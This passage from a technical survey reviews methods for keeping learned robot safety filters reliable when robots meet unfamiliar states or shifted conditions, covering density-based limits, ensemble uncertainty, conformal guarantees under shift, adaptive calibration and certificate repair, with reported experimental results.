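The remedy is to count reaching a state or taking an action unlike those in the training data as a kind of failure, like hitting a wall. The filter then avoids unfamiliar states and actions even if nobody knows whether they are dangerous.

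### Staying where the data are dense

The simplest rule is to estimate how common each state-action pair is in the data and forbid the rare ones. Kang and colleagues prove that this can fail even with perfect estimates. In their example, a robot stands at 0 on a number line and earns reward for moving right. Half the recorded runs go ten steps left and half go ten steps right. The runs that go left all stay at the left end, while those that go right each take a different action at the right end, so no single action there is common.

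A planner that looks ten steps ahead will take the right-hand branch, because all ten steps are common in the data. It then arrives at a place where every action is rare and the data contain no steps leading back. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because whatever the planning horizon, a dataset can contain a longer branch of this kind.

The states on the right-hand branch are familiar, but a robot that enters it can't avoid unfamiliar ones later. They are like the states in the unsafe set that lie outside the failure set, and the solution is similar too. A *Lyapunov density model* treats rarity as the harm and solves a version of the safety Bellman equation:

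$$G(s,u) = \max\Big\{-\log P(s,u),\ \gamma \min_{u'} G(s',u')\Big\}.$$

$P$ is the density of the data, and $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $u$. With $\gamma = 1$, $G$ measures how rare the rarest situation the robot meets will be if it stays in well-covered states as best it can. If $G$ is at most $-\log c$, the robot can keep the density at $c$ or above forever.

The method needs only a log of states and actions. It first fits a density network to the log, then trains $G$ by reinforcement learning on the recorded steps, together with a policy that keeps $G$ low. At run time, a planner samples at least a thousand actions, predicts their outcomes with a learned model, and chooses the most rewarding action whose $G$ is below the limit. If no sampled action qualifies, the robot uses the policy trained with $G$.

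Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot with 12 state variables, a lunar lander with eight, and a blood sugar controller with two. On all three, the method earned more reward than a plain density limit or a limit on the disagreement between several dynamics models. Without any limit, the planner rarely succeeded. In these tests it planned only one step ahead, the setting in which a plain density limit accounts least for later steps.

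The method also used more than familiarity to judge safety. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers labelled the points where a recorded run had ended early, such as in a fall, as rarer than anything else in the data. The data came from noisy experts, so without this label the model could have treated some falls as familiar.

### A barrier around the demonstrations

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, start from safe demonstrations recorded as camera images and actions. The demonstrations must not include states from which failure is already unavoidable. Training has four parts:

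1. Train an encoder that turns images into latents, and a model of the latent dynamics in which the action enters linearly.
2. Train an imitation model that gives the probability density of each action in each state.
3. From each demonstrated state, draw random actions, keep those with a density below a threshold, and predict where they lead after one time step.
4. Train a barrier with the usual three-part loss for neural barriers, using demonstrated states as positive examples and the states from part 3 as negative ones.

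At run time, the filter solves the usual quadratic program. The whole computation takes less than 5 ms.

In the first test, a robot seen from above had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the second, a car with a forward camera drove through a corridor with four corners, using a controller that only drove straight ahead. The table gives the percentage of time in collision (for the first robot, also the time outside the room) and the total size of the filter's corrections. For the two simpler filters, it shows results for whichever of three thresholds gave the fewest collisions.

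| Filter | Room: collision (%) | Room: corrections | Corridor: collision (%) | Corridor: corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 0 | 81.0 | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3 | 109 | 1.6 | 278 |
| Limit on the density of the action | 2.5 | 189 | 8.8 | 751 |
| Limit on ensemble disagreement | 42.9 | 53 | 78.6 | 43 |

The barrier prevented more collisions than the density limit with smaller corrections. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler filters, though, because they try 200 random actions and let the original action through if none passes. They therefore stop filtering when the robot is furthest from its data. Castañeda and colleagues also note that their training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot stays near its data.

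Tabbara and Sibai got much worse results with these barriers when they compared them with their own conservative ones. On a navigation task with two state variables, robots with the in-distribution barrier reached the goal in 5.8% of runs and collided in 34.5%, averaged over three policies. On the swimming robot, the barrier raised the average cost from 1.49 to 5.1.

They attribute the navigation result to the spacing of the training runs. An action that is unusual in one run may lead to a state that another run visited safely, so the same state gets labeled both safe and unsafe. The type of demonstration probably matters too. In Castañeda and colleagues' room, the robot moved at random and the researchers discarded runs with collisions, so the actions missing from the data were mostly dangerous. Tabbara and Sibai's demonstrator headed for a goal, which makes many harmless actions rare.

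When the same navigation task used images, the training runs lay further apart and the barrier worked better. With the two imitation policies, the barrier lowered collisions from 29% to 12% of runs, and the robot still almost always reached its goal. The density threshold remained hard to set, and a bad choice could produce a barrier with the same value everywhere.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

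The uncertainty-aware filter of Seo and colleagues extends the basic latent safety filter and learns from runs with labelled failures. After training the world model, they train five to ten further networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and action. Each network $k$ outputs a probability distribution $p_k$. The uncertainty of a step is

$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_{k} H(p_k),$$

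where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each predicts a narrow but different outcome, $u$ is large. The score therefore reflects missing data instead of randomness in the world.

The researchers calibrated the threshold $\epsilon$ on held-out runs. For each of 100 runs of a simulated block task, they found the level that 95% of the steps stayed below, then set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these levels. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of having at most 5% of its steps above $\epsilon$. This limits false alarms on familiar runs, but not the number of unfamiliar steps the filter misses, because calibration uses no examples of such steps.

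The filter combines both kinds of failure in one margin,

$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the output of the failure classifier and $\kappa$ is a positive weight. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then solves the discounted safety Bellman equation with this margin, so the backup policy also learns to avoid unfamiliar steps. At run time, the filter switches to the backup policy if the proposed action has an uncertainty above $\epsilon$ or leads to a latent with too low a safety value.

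In a test with a simulated car, the filter was trained on 1,000 runs that never entered the failure set. It learned the boundary from unfamiliarity alone, and it accepted 5% of unsafe states and refused 7% of safe ones. A filter that ignored the action and scored only how unusual the predicted latent was accepted 44% of the unsafe states. This is the same problem as in the jumping car example, where the car's predicted position looks normal.

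The block task was harder. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Completed safely (%) | Failed (%) | Unfinished (%) | Actions replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Basic latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Uncertainty-aware, trained on successes only | 71 | 28 | 1 | 14 |
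| Uncertainty-aware | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |

Counting unfamiliar steps as failures lowered the failure rate by ten percentage points compared with the basic filter. Training on successes alone removed most of this gain, so examples of known failures still help.

The researchers used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded Jenga runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the basic filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. Because the test included only failed runs, it can't show how often the filter would stop a good move.

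### Refusing what is new but harmless

Each method can stop a robot from doing something safe just because it is unfamiliar. When the density limit was too strict, Kang and colleagues' hopper stayed near its data by standing still and did not do its task. They describe the limit as a knob, with stricter settings giving more protection against model errors but less freedom to do the task.

Seo and colleagues' filter showed the same trade-off when they used it with an imitation policy on the block task. Failures fell from 44% to 15%, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%. In one of the car tests, they had to exempt the area outside the map from the penalty by hand. Driving there was safe but unfamiliar, so the penalty would have discouraged the car from getting away from the obstacle. The exemption used the car's true position, which a filter that works from images wouldn't normally have.

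One of their replies is that a better measure of uncertainty causes fewer needless refusals. With an ensemble score that didn't separate missing knowledge from randomness, 28% of the block runs didn't finish, compared with 8% for the method's own score. The failure rate was slightly lower, at 18% compared with 20%.

More data also helps. In another car test, the training set contained 1,000 careful runs and a varying number of random ones. With 50 random runs, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) was 93% for the uncertainty-aware filter and 84% for the basic filter. With 500 or more, both reached 97%. The penalty on unfamiliar steps therefore matters most when failures are rare in the data.

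Caution is justified in some unfamiliar states. When Seo and colleagues changed the size, weight and friction of the blocks, the original policy failed in 52% of runs, and the basic filter reduced this only to 49%. The uncertainty-aware filter reduced it to 22% and raised safe completions from 48% to 64%. The filter also tolerated a harmless change in the real Jenga game, where recolouring the target block left the uncertainty below the threshold, but this was a demonstration and did not include error rates.

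### When the backup policy leaves the data

A filter's replacement action can be as unfamiliar as the one it blocks. On the block task, the basic latent filter raised the imitation policy's failure rate from 44% to 51%. Seo and colleagues found that the filter's backup policy sometimes proposed unfamiliar actions because the filter overestimated their safety.

Penalizing unfamiliar steps during training makes this less likely but can't rule it out, especially if the robot starts in an unfamiliar situation. Seo and colleagues therefore add a third option to the switching rule, in which the robot halts and asks a person for help if the backup action's uncertainty is also above $\epsilon$. They show the arm halting in several scenes that look very different from the training data but don't measure how reliably it does so.

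Halting suits an arm beside a Jenga tower, but it doesn't help the wall robot, which needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s even with full braking. A walking robot or a drone may have no safe way to halt. Such a machine would have to recognize unfamiliar situations early enough to get back to familiar ones, which the value functions in these methods are meant to make possible.

### Familiar scenes with new dynamics

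An ensemble's disagreement score depends only on the current latent and the action, so a hazard that changes neither can't change the score. The stiffer bags of sweets that made the basic latent filter fail were close to this case, since they looked much like the old bags but moved differently.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this directly with a simulated car that drives through a slippery zone, which makes it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. In the run they analyse, the ensemble's uncertainty hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. A map of the uncertainty scores showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The networks in the ensemble had all learned from the same data, so they agreed on the wrong prediction.

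Cao and Bansal use the prediction error itself as the warning. Their method takes an existing latent safety filter and adds three steps to each cycle:

1. Measure the distance between the latent that the world model predicted and the latent that the encoder computes from the new image.
2. Update a radius that most of these errors should stay within. It is a percentile of the errors so far, initially the 80th in their robot-arm tests. Each error outside the radius raises the percentile by four points, and each error inside lowers it by one.
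3. Search all latents within this radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value, and use that value to decide whether to switch to the backup policy.

A cap on the radius, set from calibration runs, keeps the search from reaching latents that don't correspond to anything real. When the model predicts well, the radius shrinks and the filter behaves almost like the basic filter. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

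The next test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With an unaltered world model, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the others. They then gave the world model the wrong time step or delayed images. Their filter then completed the most tasks and had far fewer failures than the basic filter. The uncertainty-aware filter failed even less often, but it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than it had with the unaltered model, which they attribute to a task policy that had never learned to resume after an intervention.

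In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, only Cao and Bansal's filter and the uncertainty-aware one still prevented many. With images two thirds of a second old, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. Replays don't respond to what the filter does, so this test couldn't detect stalling like that seen in simulation. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 ms per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for an arm controlled 15 times a second.

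Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings for the real arm, the bound is 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with 75% probability.

The method reacts to prediction errors, so it can prevent harm only if an error appears early enough. The car had several steps of warning in the slippery zone. The wall robot on a wet floor might get none, since its predictions stay correct while it coasts. The first error appears when it brakes 1 m from the wall, and by then it needs 2 m to stop.

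## Safety guarantees when deployment differs from the data

Conformal calibration guarantees an error rate only for new examples from the same source as the calibration data. If the robot works under slightly different conditions, a weaker guarantee still holds, and two simple formulas give the size of the reduction.

### How a guarantee decays

The *total variation* distance $t$ between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A filter error is one such event, so if calibration limits its probability to $\delta$, the limit under the new conditions is

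$$\delta + t.$$

With $\delta = 0.02$ and $t = 0.1$, the bound rises from 2% to 12%. Suppose an engineer calibrates the wall robot's filter on a dry floor, but the floor is wet in one out of ten runs during deployment. The other nine runs are like the calibration runs, so $t$ is at most 0.1. If the filter fails on every wet run, the failure rate is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1$, or 11.8%, just below the bound. On a floor that is always wet, every stop takes twice the distance and no run matches a dry one. Then $t = 1$, and the bound no longer limits the failure rate.

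Another measure of shift is a ratio. If no outcome is more than $\rho$ times as likely in use as in calibration, the bound becomes

$$\rho\,\delta.$$

With $\rho = 3$, a 2% error rate can rise to 6%. This measure suits a shift in which familiar situations become more common. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs were fast approaches to the wall, and all the errors happened in those runs. If 30% of runs in use are fast, the error rate triples to 6%. The first formula allows an error rate of 22%, because $t$ is 0.2 here. The ratio gives no useful limit for the occasional wet floor, because the calibration data contain no wet runs and $\rho$ is therefore infinite.

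Small shifts also compound over a run. If some outcomes are 5% more likely than in calibration at each of 60 steps, a whole run can be up to about 19 times as likely, which weakens a 2% bound to 37%.

Engineers seldom know $t$ or $\rho$, because both depend on conditions the robot has not encountered yet. Once they have enough runs from the new conditions to estimate either one, they could recalibrate on those runs. Camera images make the estimate harder, since two sets of images practically never contain the same image. Comparing the filter's danger scores instead of the images is easier, but a bound on false acceptances concerns the scores of dangerous actions, so engineers would have to collect dangerous actions under the new conditions.

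*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of existing methods when the deployment distribution shifts away from the calibration distribution. Some assume that the shift stays within a range that must be known exactly. Others reweight the calibration data by the likelihood ratio between the two distributions, and errors in the estimated ratio weaken the guarantee.

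### The filter changes its own data

A filter can cause a shift even if the floor, the lighting and the task stay the same, because it replaces actions and so changes which states the robot visits. For example, an unfiltered robot on its way to a crash crosses the edge of the safe set quickly, whereas a filter that makes the smallest possible correction may keep the robot near that edge for a long time.

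*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes the same effect for neural network controllers in general. Engineers record the training data while another controller runs the machine, and the machine reaches different states once the network takes over. In a simulation of a single joint with nonlinear stiffness, a network with fixed weights drifted from the intended movement, while slow, limited weight updates during use kept it close.

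Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which calibration turns a safe system into one that always fails. The state is a single number $x$ that starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. The model predicts that $x$ changes at the rate $u$, but the true rate is $-(1+x)u$, so the control moves $x$ in the opposite direction from the prediction. The calibration policy always applies $u = -0.3$, which moves $x$ away from zero, so every calibration run is safe. The model's error is $(2+x)\lvert u\rvert$, which stays fairly small because the control is small. In 90% of two-second runs, the error never exceeds about 1.34.

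A barrier filter now has to choose an action that is safe for any model error up to 1.34. With $h = x$ and $k = 0.5$, it requires

$$u \ \ge\ 1.34 - 0.5x.$$

For every starting state, this is a push of at least 0.84 in the direction that the model predicts is safe but that actually leads to failure. Every run has a model error above 1.34 and fails within two seconds.

A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but a milder form of the problem occurred in a more realistic simulation. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gave a quadcopter's filter a larger safety margin, the quadcopter stopped more abruptly near obstacles. The model of the quadcopter ignores damping, which matters more in abrupt manoeuvres, so the larger margin made the model less accurate.

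### Carrying a guarantee across a policy update

Their remedy is to change the filter in small steps and allow for the shift that each step causes. Like the robust output CBF of Lindemann and colleagues, the filter tightens the barrier condition to allow for model errors, here up to a margin $r$. The method adjusts $r$ in rounds:

1. Run the robot with the current margin $r_j$ from random starting states and record the largest model error in each run.
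2. Use conformal calibration to find the level $q_j$ that most of these errors stay below.
3. Choose the smallest new margin that satisfies $r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,\lvert r_{j+1} - r_j\rvert$.

The constant $\kappa$ limits how much the largest error in a run can change when the margin changes by one unit. Suppose the current margin is 2, the calibrated error is 1, and $\kappa = 0.3$. A new margin of 1 could be too small, because the new policy might produce larger errors than the old one. The rule gives 1.23, and the extra 0.23 covers the increase in error that changing the margin could cause.

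The guarantee is then that, with a chosen confidence, a run with the updated filter stays in the kept set with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability applies to the whole run, not to a single decision. The guarantee requires the starting states to come from the same distribution in every round, $h$ to be a valid barrier for the new margin, and the dynamics, the model and the filter to vary smoothly. The value of $\kappa$ that follows from these smoothness limits grows exponentially with the length of the run, so in practice engineers may have to estimate it from data. The guarantee covers only the shift caused by the filter, not other changes such as a wet floor.

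The researchers tested the method in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, where the model's errors grew near the obstacles. The robot had two state variables, and the filter set its velocity directly. Without a margin for model error, 74% of runs ended in a collision. The table compares three ways of choosing the margin, with a target of 90% for the middle column.

| Method | Final margin | Runs with model error within the margin (%) | Runs without collision (%) |
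|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 2.25 | 67 | 100 |
| Recalibrate each round, with no allowance for the update | 2.34 | 87 | 100 |
| Recalibrate with the allowance | 2.38 | 99.8 | 100 |

None of the methods had a collision in the maze, but only the full method reached the target. The experiment therefore shows that the full method's guarantee can hold where the simpler methods' guarantees fail, but it does not show that the full method is actually safer.

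Repeatedly updating the margin improved the quadcopter's performance. With the initial margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the whole group of obstacles, and with a margin calibrated once, it got stuck between them. The repeated updates found a margin that let it fly between them while keeping the required distance. This experiment used $\kappa = 0.6$, but the proof that the margin converges requires $\kappa$ below 1/3.

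### Moving the threshold after each error

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. It treats the error level as a dial and turns it after every decision:

$$a_{i+1} = a_i + \eta\,(\delta - e_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the level that sets the threshold for decision $i$, $\delta$ is the target error rate, $\eta$ is a step size, and $e_i$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An error lowers the level, which makes the next threshold stricter, and a correct decision relaxes the threshold slightly. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines this approach with learned safety filters. The radius in Cao and Bansal's latent filter follows the same rule, with $\delta = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$.

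Adding up all the updates gives the error rate over $N$ decisions:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i = \delta + \frac{a_1 - a_{N+1}}{\eta N}.$$

The level cannot fall far below zero, because at zero the method allows for every possible outcome and makes no further errors. The last term therefore shrinks as $N$ grows. With Cao and Bansal's settings and a starting level of 0.2, but no cap on the radius, the error rate is at most 25% after 100 decisions and 20.5% after 1,000. This simple argument does not hold with their cap, because errors can then continue at the strictest setting.

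This bound holds for any sequence of conditions, but it limits the long-run average error rate, not the risk of the next decision. A target of 2% permits 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a single error may be enough for a crash. A filter that recognizes danger poorly can also meet the target by alternating between mistakes and complete refusal. With $\eta = 0.05$, one error lowers the level from 2% to −2.9%, and the filter then refuses everything for about 30 decisions.

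The rule also requires knowing whether each decision was an error. If the error is a crash, the update comes too late, and if the filter refuses an action, nobody finds out whether the action was dangerous. Cao and Bansal solve this by applying the rule to prediction errors, which the robot can measure at every step. But the bound then limits wrong predictions rather than failures. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control.

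### Hidden changes in mass or friction

A robot that carries a heavier load still obeys the same physical laws, but with a different mass. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate the effect of such hidden quantities while the robot is running. Before deployment, they train several networks $g_1, \dots, g_m$, whose weighted sum predicts the next state:

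$$\hat s' = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, g_i(s,u).$$

During deployment, the networks stay fixed and the robot only fits the weights $b_i$ to its recent movements by least squares, which is fast because there are few weights. Suppose one network describes the wall robot's braking on a dry floor, at 2 m/s², and another describes its braking on a wet floor, at 1 m/s². If the robot now slows at 1.5 m/s², both weights are 0.5. The policy receives the weights as an extra input, so it can adapt without retraining.

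The filter, which Kwon and colleagues call a shield, samples several actions from the policy and predicts their outcomes with the current weights. Conformal prediction supplies a margin for the prediction error, and the shield discards actions whose predicted outcome is too close to a violation. The researchers also train the policy to need less correction by penalizing actions in regions where its expected future cost is high. The penalty is zero for a policy that never causes a violation, so it doesn't change which violation-free policy earns the most reward.

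The theory relates the prediction errors to the *average cost rate*, the long-run share of time steps with a violation. At ten steps a second, a rate of 1% means one violating step every ten seconds on average, so like a CMDP's budget, it suits minor violations better than collisions. In simulated Safe-Gym tasks, Kwon and colleagues' method balanced reward and safety better than earlier methods, including when the hidden quantities had values that did not occur in training. They did not test it on a physical robot.

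The method assumes that the trained networks can be combined to describe the new dynamics. This probably holds for a slightly heavier load but may not for a broken wheel. The robot also has to move in a way that reveals the change. The wall robot, for example, learns nothing about a wet floor until it brakes, so a brief brake test far from the wall would help. Lippi describes a related problem, the *identifiability trap*, in which a controller that keeps a machine steady deprives the learner of informative data.

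### Learning the wind during flight

The neural barriers of Pan and colleagues learn the motion model's errors during flight, so they don't need a set of networks prepared for possible changes. The filter computes an action 100 times a second, while the error bound updates ten times a second and the network twice a second. The slower learning doesn't delay the controls, but the filter always works with a slightly outdated network, and the error bound has to cover the resulting error.

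Pan and colleagues set the bound by weighted conformal prediction, which counts recent errors more than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues, who developed this weighting, showed that it reduces the effect of drift, but that the error probability can still rise by a weighted average of the distances between past and present conditions. Pan and colleagues omit this term from their guarantee, so the guarantee holds only if conditions barely change within the recent data.

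The drone also cannot measure the true difference in dynamics directly. It can estimate the difference from two successive states, or use a bound that follows from measured positions and limits on how fast the dynamics change. The bound has a proof but is very cautious. In one simulation with a force that changed over time, using the bound kept the robot 2.6 m from the obstacle on average, compared with 0.4 m using the estimate. The flight tests used the estimate, so their error bounds depend on its accuracy.

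In the simulations, the target was for the true difference to lie within the bound only 60% of the time, because a higher target made the filter too cautious at first. With the estimate, the measured share ranged from 57% to 82%, and there were no violations. An error outside the bound evidently doesn't always push the robot towards the obstacle.

Pan and colleagues raised the target to 90% for the real 38-gram quadrotor in the wind. The limit was a horizontal distance of 1 m from the centre of each obstacle. The values in the table are averages over five flights.

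| Controller | Time in violation (%) | Average distance to the obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier that does not learn the wind | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Earlier adaptive barriers with a fixed formula for the wind | 53 | 0.06 |
| Neural barrier, learning from 4 seconds of data onwards | 1.43 | 0.18 |
| Neural barrier, learning from 20 seconds of data onwards | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Neural barrier, trained beforehand on one 150-second flight | 0.41 | 0.14 |
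| Neural barrier, trained beforehand on two such flights | 1.38 | 0.12 |

The neural barriers were far safer than the earlier adaptive ones. They were less safe than the simple robust barrier, but they let the drone fly closer to the obstacles. The second training flight also brought the drone closer, but with more violations. For a drone with plenty of room, the robust barrier would be the better choice.

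### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

The methods so far deal with errors in the model of the robot's motion. If someone puts a vase in front of the wall, the motion is as expected but the failure set has grown. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study this case for a *barrier certificate*, which proves that one particular policy is safe. They draw a box in the state space around the new obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, the method tries three repairs in turn:

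1. Keep the policy and change only the last layer of a certificate network that already works elsewhere. The certificate's conditions are linear in the weights of this layer, so a standard linear program can find suitable weights quickly.
2. If no weights work, adjust the policy as well, and solve the linear program again after each adjustment.
3. If this also fails, train a new policy and a new certificate for the box alone.

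The method enforces the conditions on a grid of states and uses the same Lipschitz argument as Robey and colleagues to cover the states in between, so it also needs exponentially more points as the number of state variables grows. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates fit together where the robot enters and leaves the box.

The method proves safety for every run from an allowed starting state, with no error rate. But it requires the dynamics to be known and unchanged, and another system must detect the new obstacle and supply its position.

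Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four small simulated systems, including a pendulum and a car on a hill. Their method repaired the certificate every time. Retraining the whole policy and certificate succeeded for only three of the first obstacles and exceeded the two-hour limit in the other cases shown in detail. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times therefore comes from three comparisons, ranging from about 3.5 to 26 times. After all five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones.

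The pendulum needed local retraining. Its first repair took 15 minutes, but later ones took less than 90 seconds. During a repair, the robot has to stop or rely on another filter.

The size of the box also affects repair. At 60% of the default size, the first two stages failed on both systems for which the main results report this test. One possible reason is that the robot may already be unable to avoid the obstacle when it enters a small box. For example, if the box began half a metre before the vase, the wall robot entering at 2 m/s would hit the vase whatever the policy did inside the box. At 140% of the default size, repair required retraining and took about 7 minutes for the car and 14 for the pendulum.

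A runtime filter could protect the robot from the new obstacle without repair, but it would have to intervene every time the robot encountered it. In 200 runs of one system with three new obstacles, such a filter intervened 1,354 times and used 573 seconds of computing in total. Repair was done once and took 96 seconds. It therefore takes less computing than the filter after about 34 runs, which makes it suitable for obstacles that stay where they are. All 200 runs succeeded with the repaired certificate, compared with 97% with the filter.

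### Failure detectors for altered scenes and instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies also have to cope with new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) improves a detector that warns when such a policy is about to fail at a task. A failed task isn't always harmful, and a person or another system has to decide how to respond to a warning.

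The underlying detector, SAFE, uses the VLA policy's internal activity to estimate the risk of failure at each step. It raises an alarm if the estimate crosses a threshold that changes during the run. Calibration uses only successful runs and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of them would trigger an alarm. Calibration therefore limits false alarms but gives no bound on missed failures.

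SAFECAST adds a *contrast set* to the data by rerunning the policy in ordinary scenes with distracting objects added or the instruction reworded. It uses these altered runs both to train the detector and to calibrate its threshold. The ratio $\rho$ shows why this can help. For the policy π0 on a real arm, the calibration data had 14 successful ordinary runs and 9 successful altered ones. If every successful run during deployment resembled the altered ones, no outcome would be more than 23/9, or about 2.6, times as likely as in the combined data. The false-alarm rate could then rise by at most that factor, a limit that would not exist without the altered runs.

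The tests also used new tasks and different starting positions on the real arm, which even this argument doesn't cover. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

The evaluation used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures detected, and the area under the curve of detected failures against false alarms. Because this curve covers only nine threshold settings, the area is not comparable with an ordinary AUROC, for which random guessing gives 0.5.

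| Policy and setting | F1 if every run triggers an alarm | F1: SAFE | F1: SAFECAST | Area: SAFE | Area: SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The contrast set improved both measures for every policy. But for π0 on the real arm, raising an alarm in every run would have given a higher F1 score than either detector. Most runs failed (about 58%, judging from that score), so constant alarms would often have been right. The detectors' lower scores mean that they missed many failures or raised many false alarms. Constant alarms still wouldn't be useful, because the robot would never finish a task.

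In simulation, altering both the scene and the instruction worked better than altering only one. In another test, a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on altered runs of the real arm did better than one trained and calibrated only on the small set of real runs. This approach would save work on the robot, but the altered runs must still resemble the conditions the robot will face in deployment.

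### What each method covers

The table compares the six approaches. For adaptive conformal inference, it uses the tests by Cao and Bansal.

| Method | Shift covered | Main assumption | What is bounded | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin updates by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | The filter's effect on its own data | A known limit on how much an update can increase the model error | Chance that a run leaves the kept set | Simulated quadcopter |
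| Adaptive conformal inference | Any | The robot can observe each error | Long-run share of errors | Real robot arm |
| Shield by Kwon and colleagues | Hidden changes in mass, friction or gravity | The trained networks can be combined to describe the new dynamics | Long-run share of steps in violation | Simulated Safe-Gym tasks |
| Neural barriers by Pan and colleagues | Wind and payloads | Smooth dynamics that change little within the recent data | Chance that the model error exceeds its margin at a given moment | Real 38-gram quadrotor |
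| Certificate repair by Lv and colleagues | New obstacles | Known, unchanged dynamics and a known obstacle position | No failure in any run from an allowed start | Small simulated systems such as a pendulum |
| Contrast sets by Rajaprakash and colleagues | Altered scenes and instructions | Use resembles the altered runs | False alarms, but only if the assumption holds | VLA policies on a real arm |
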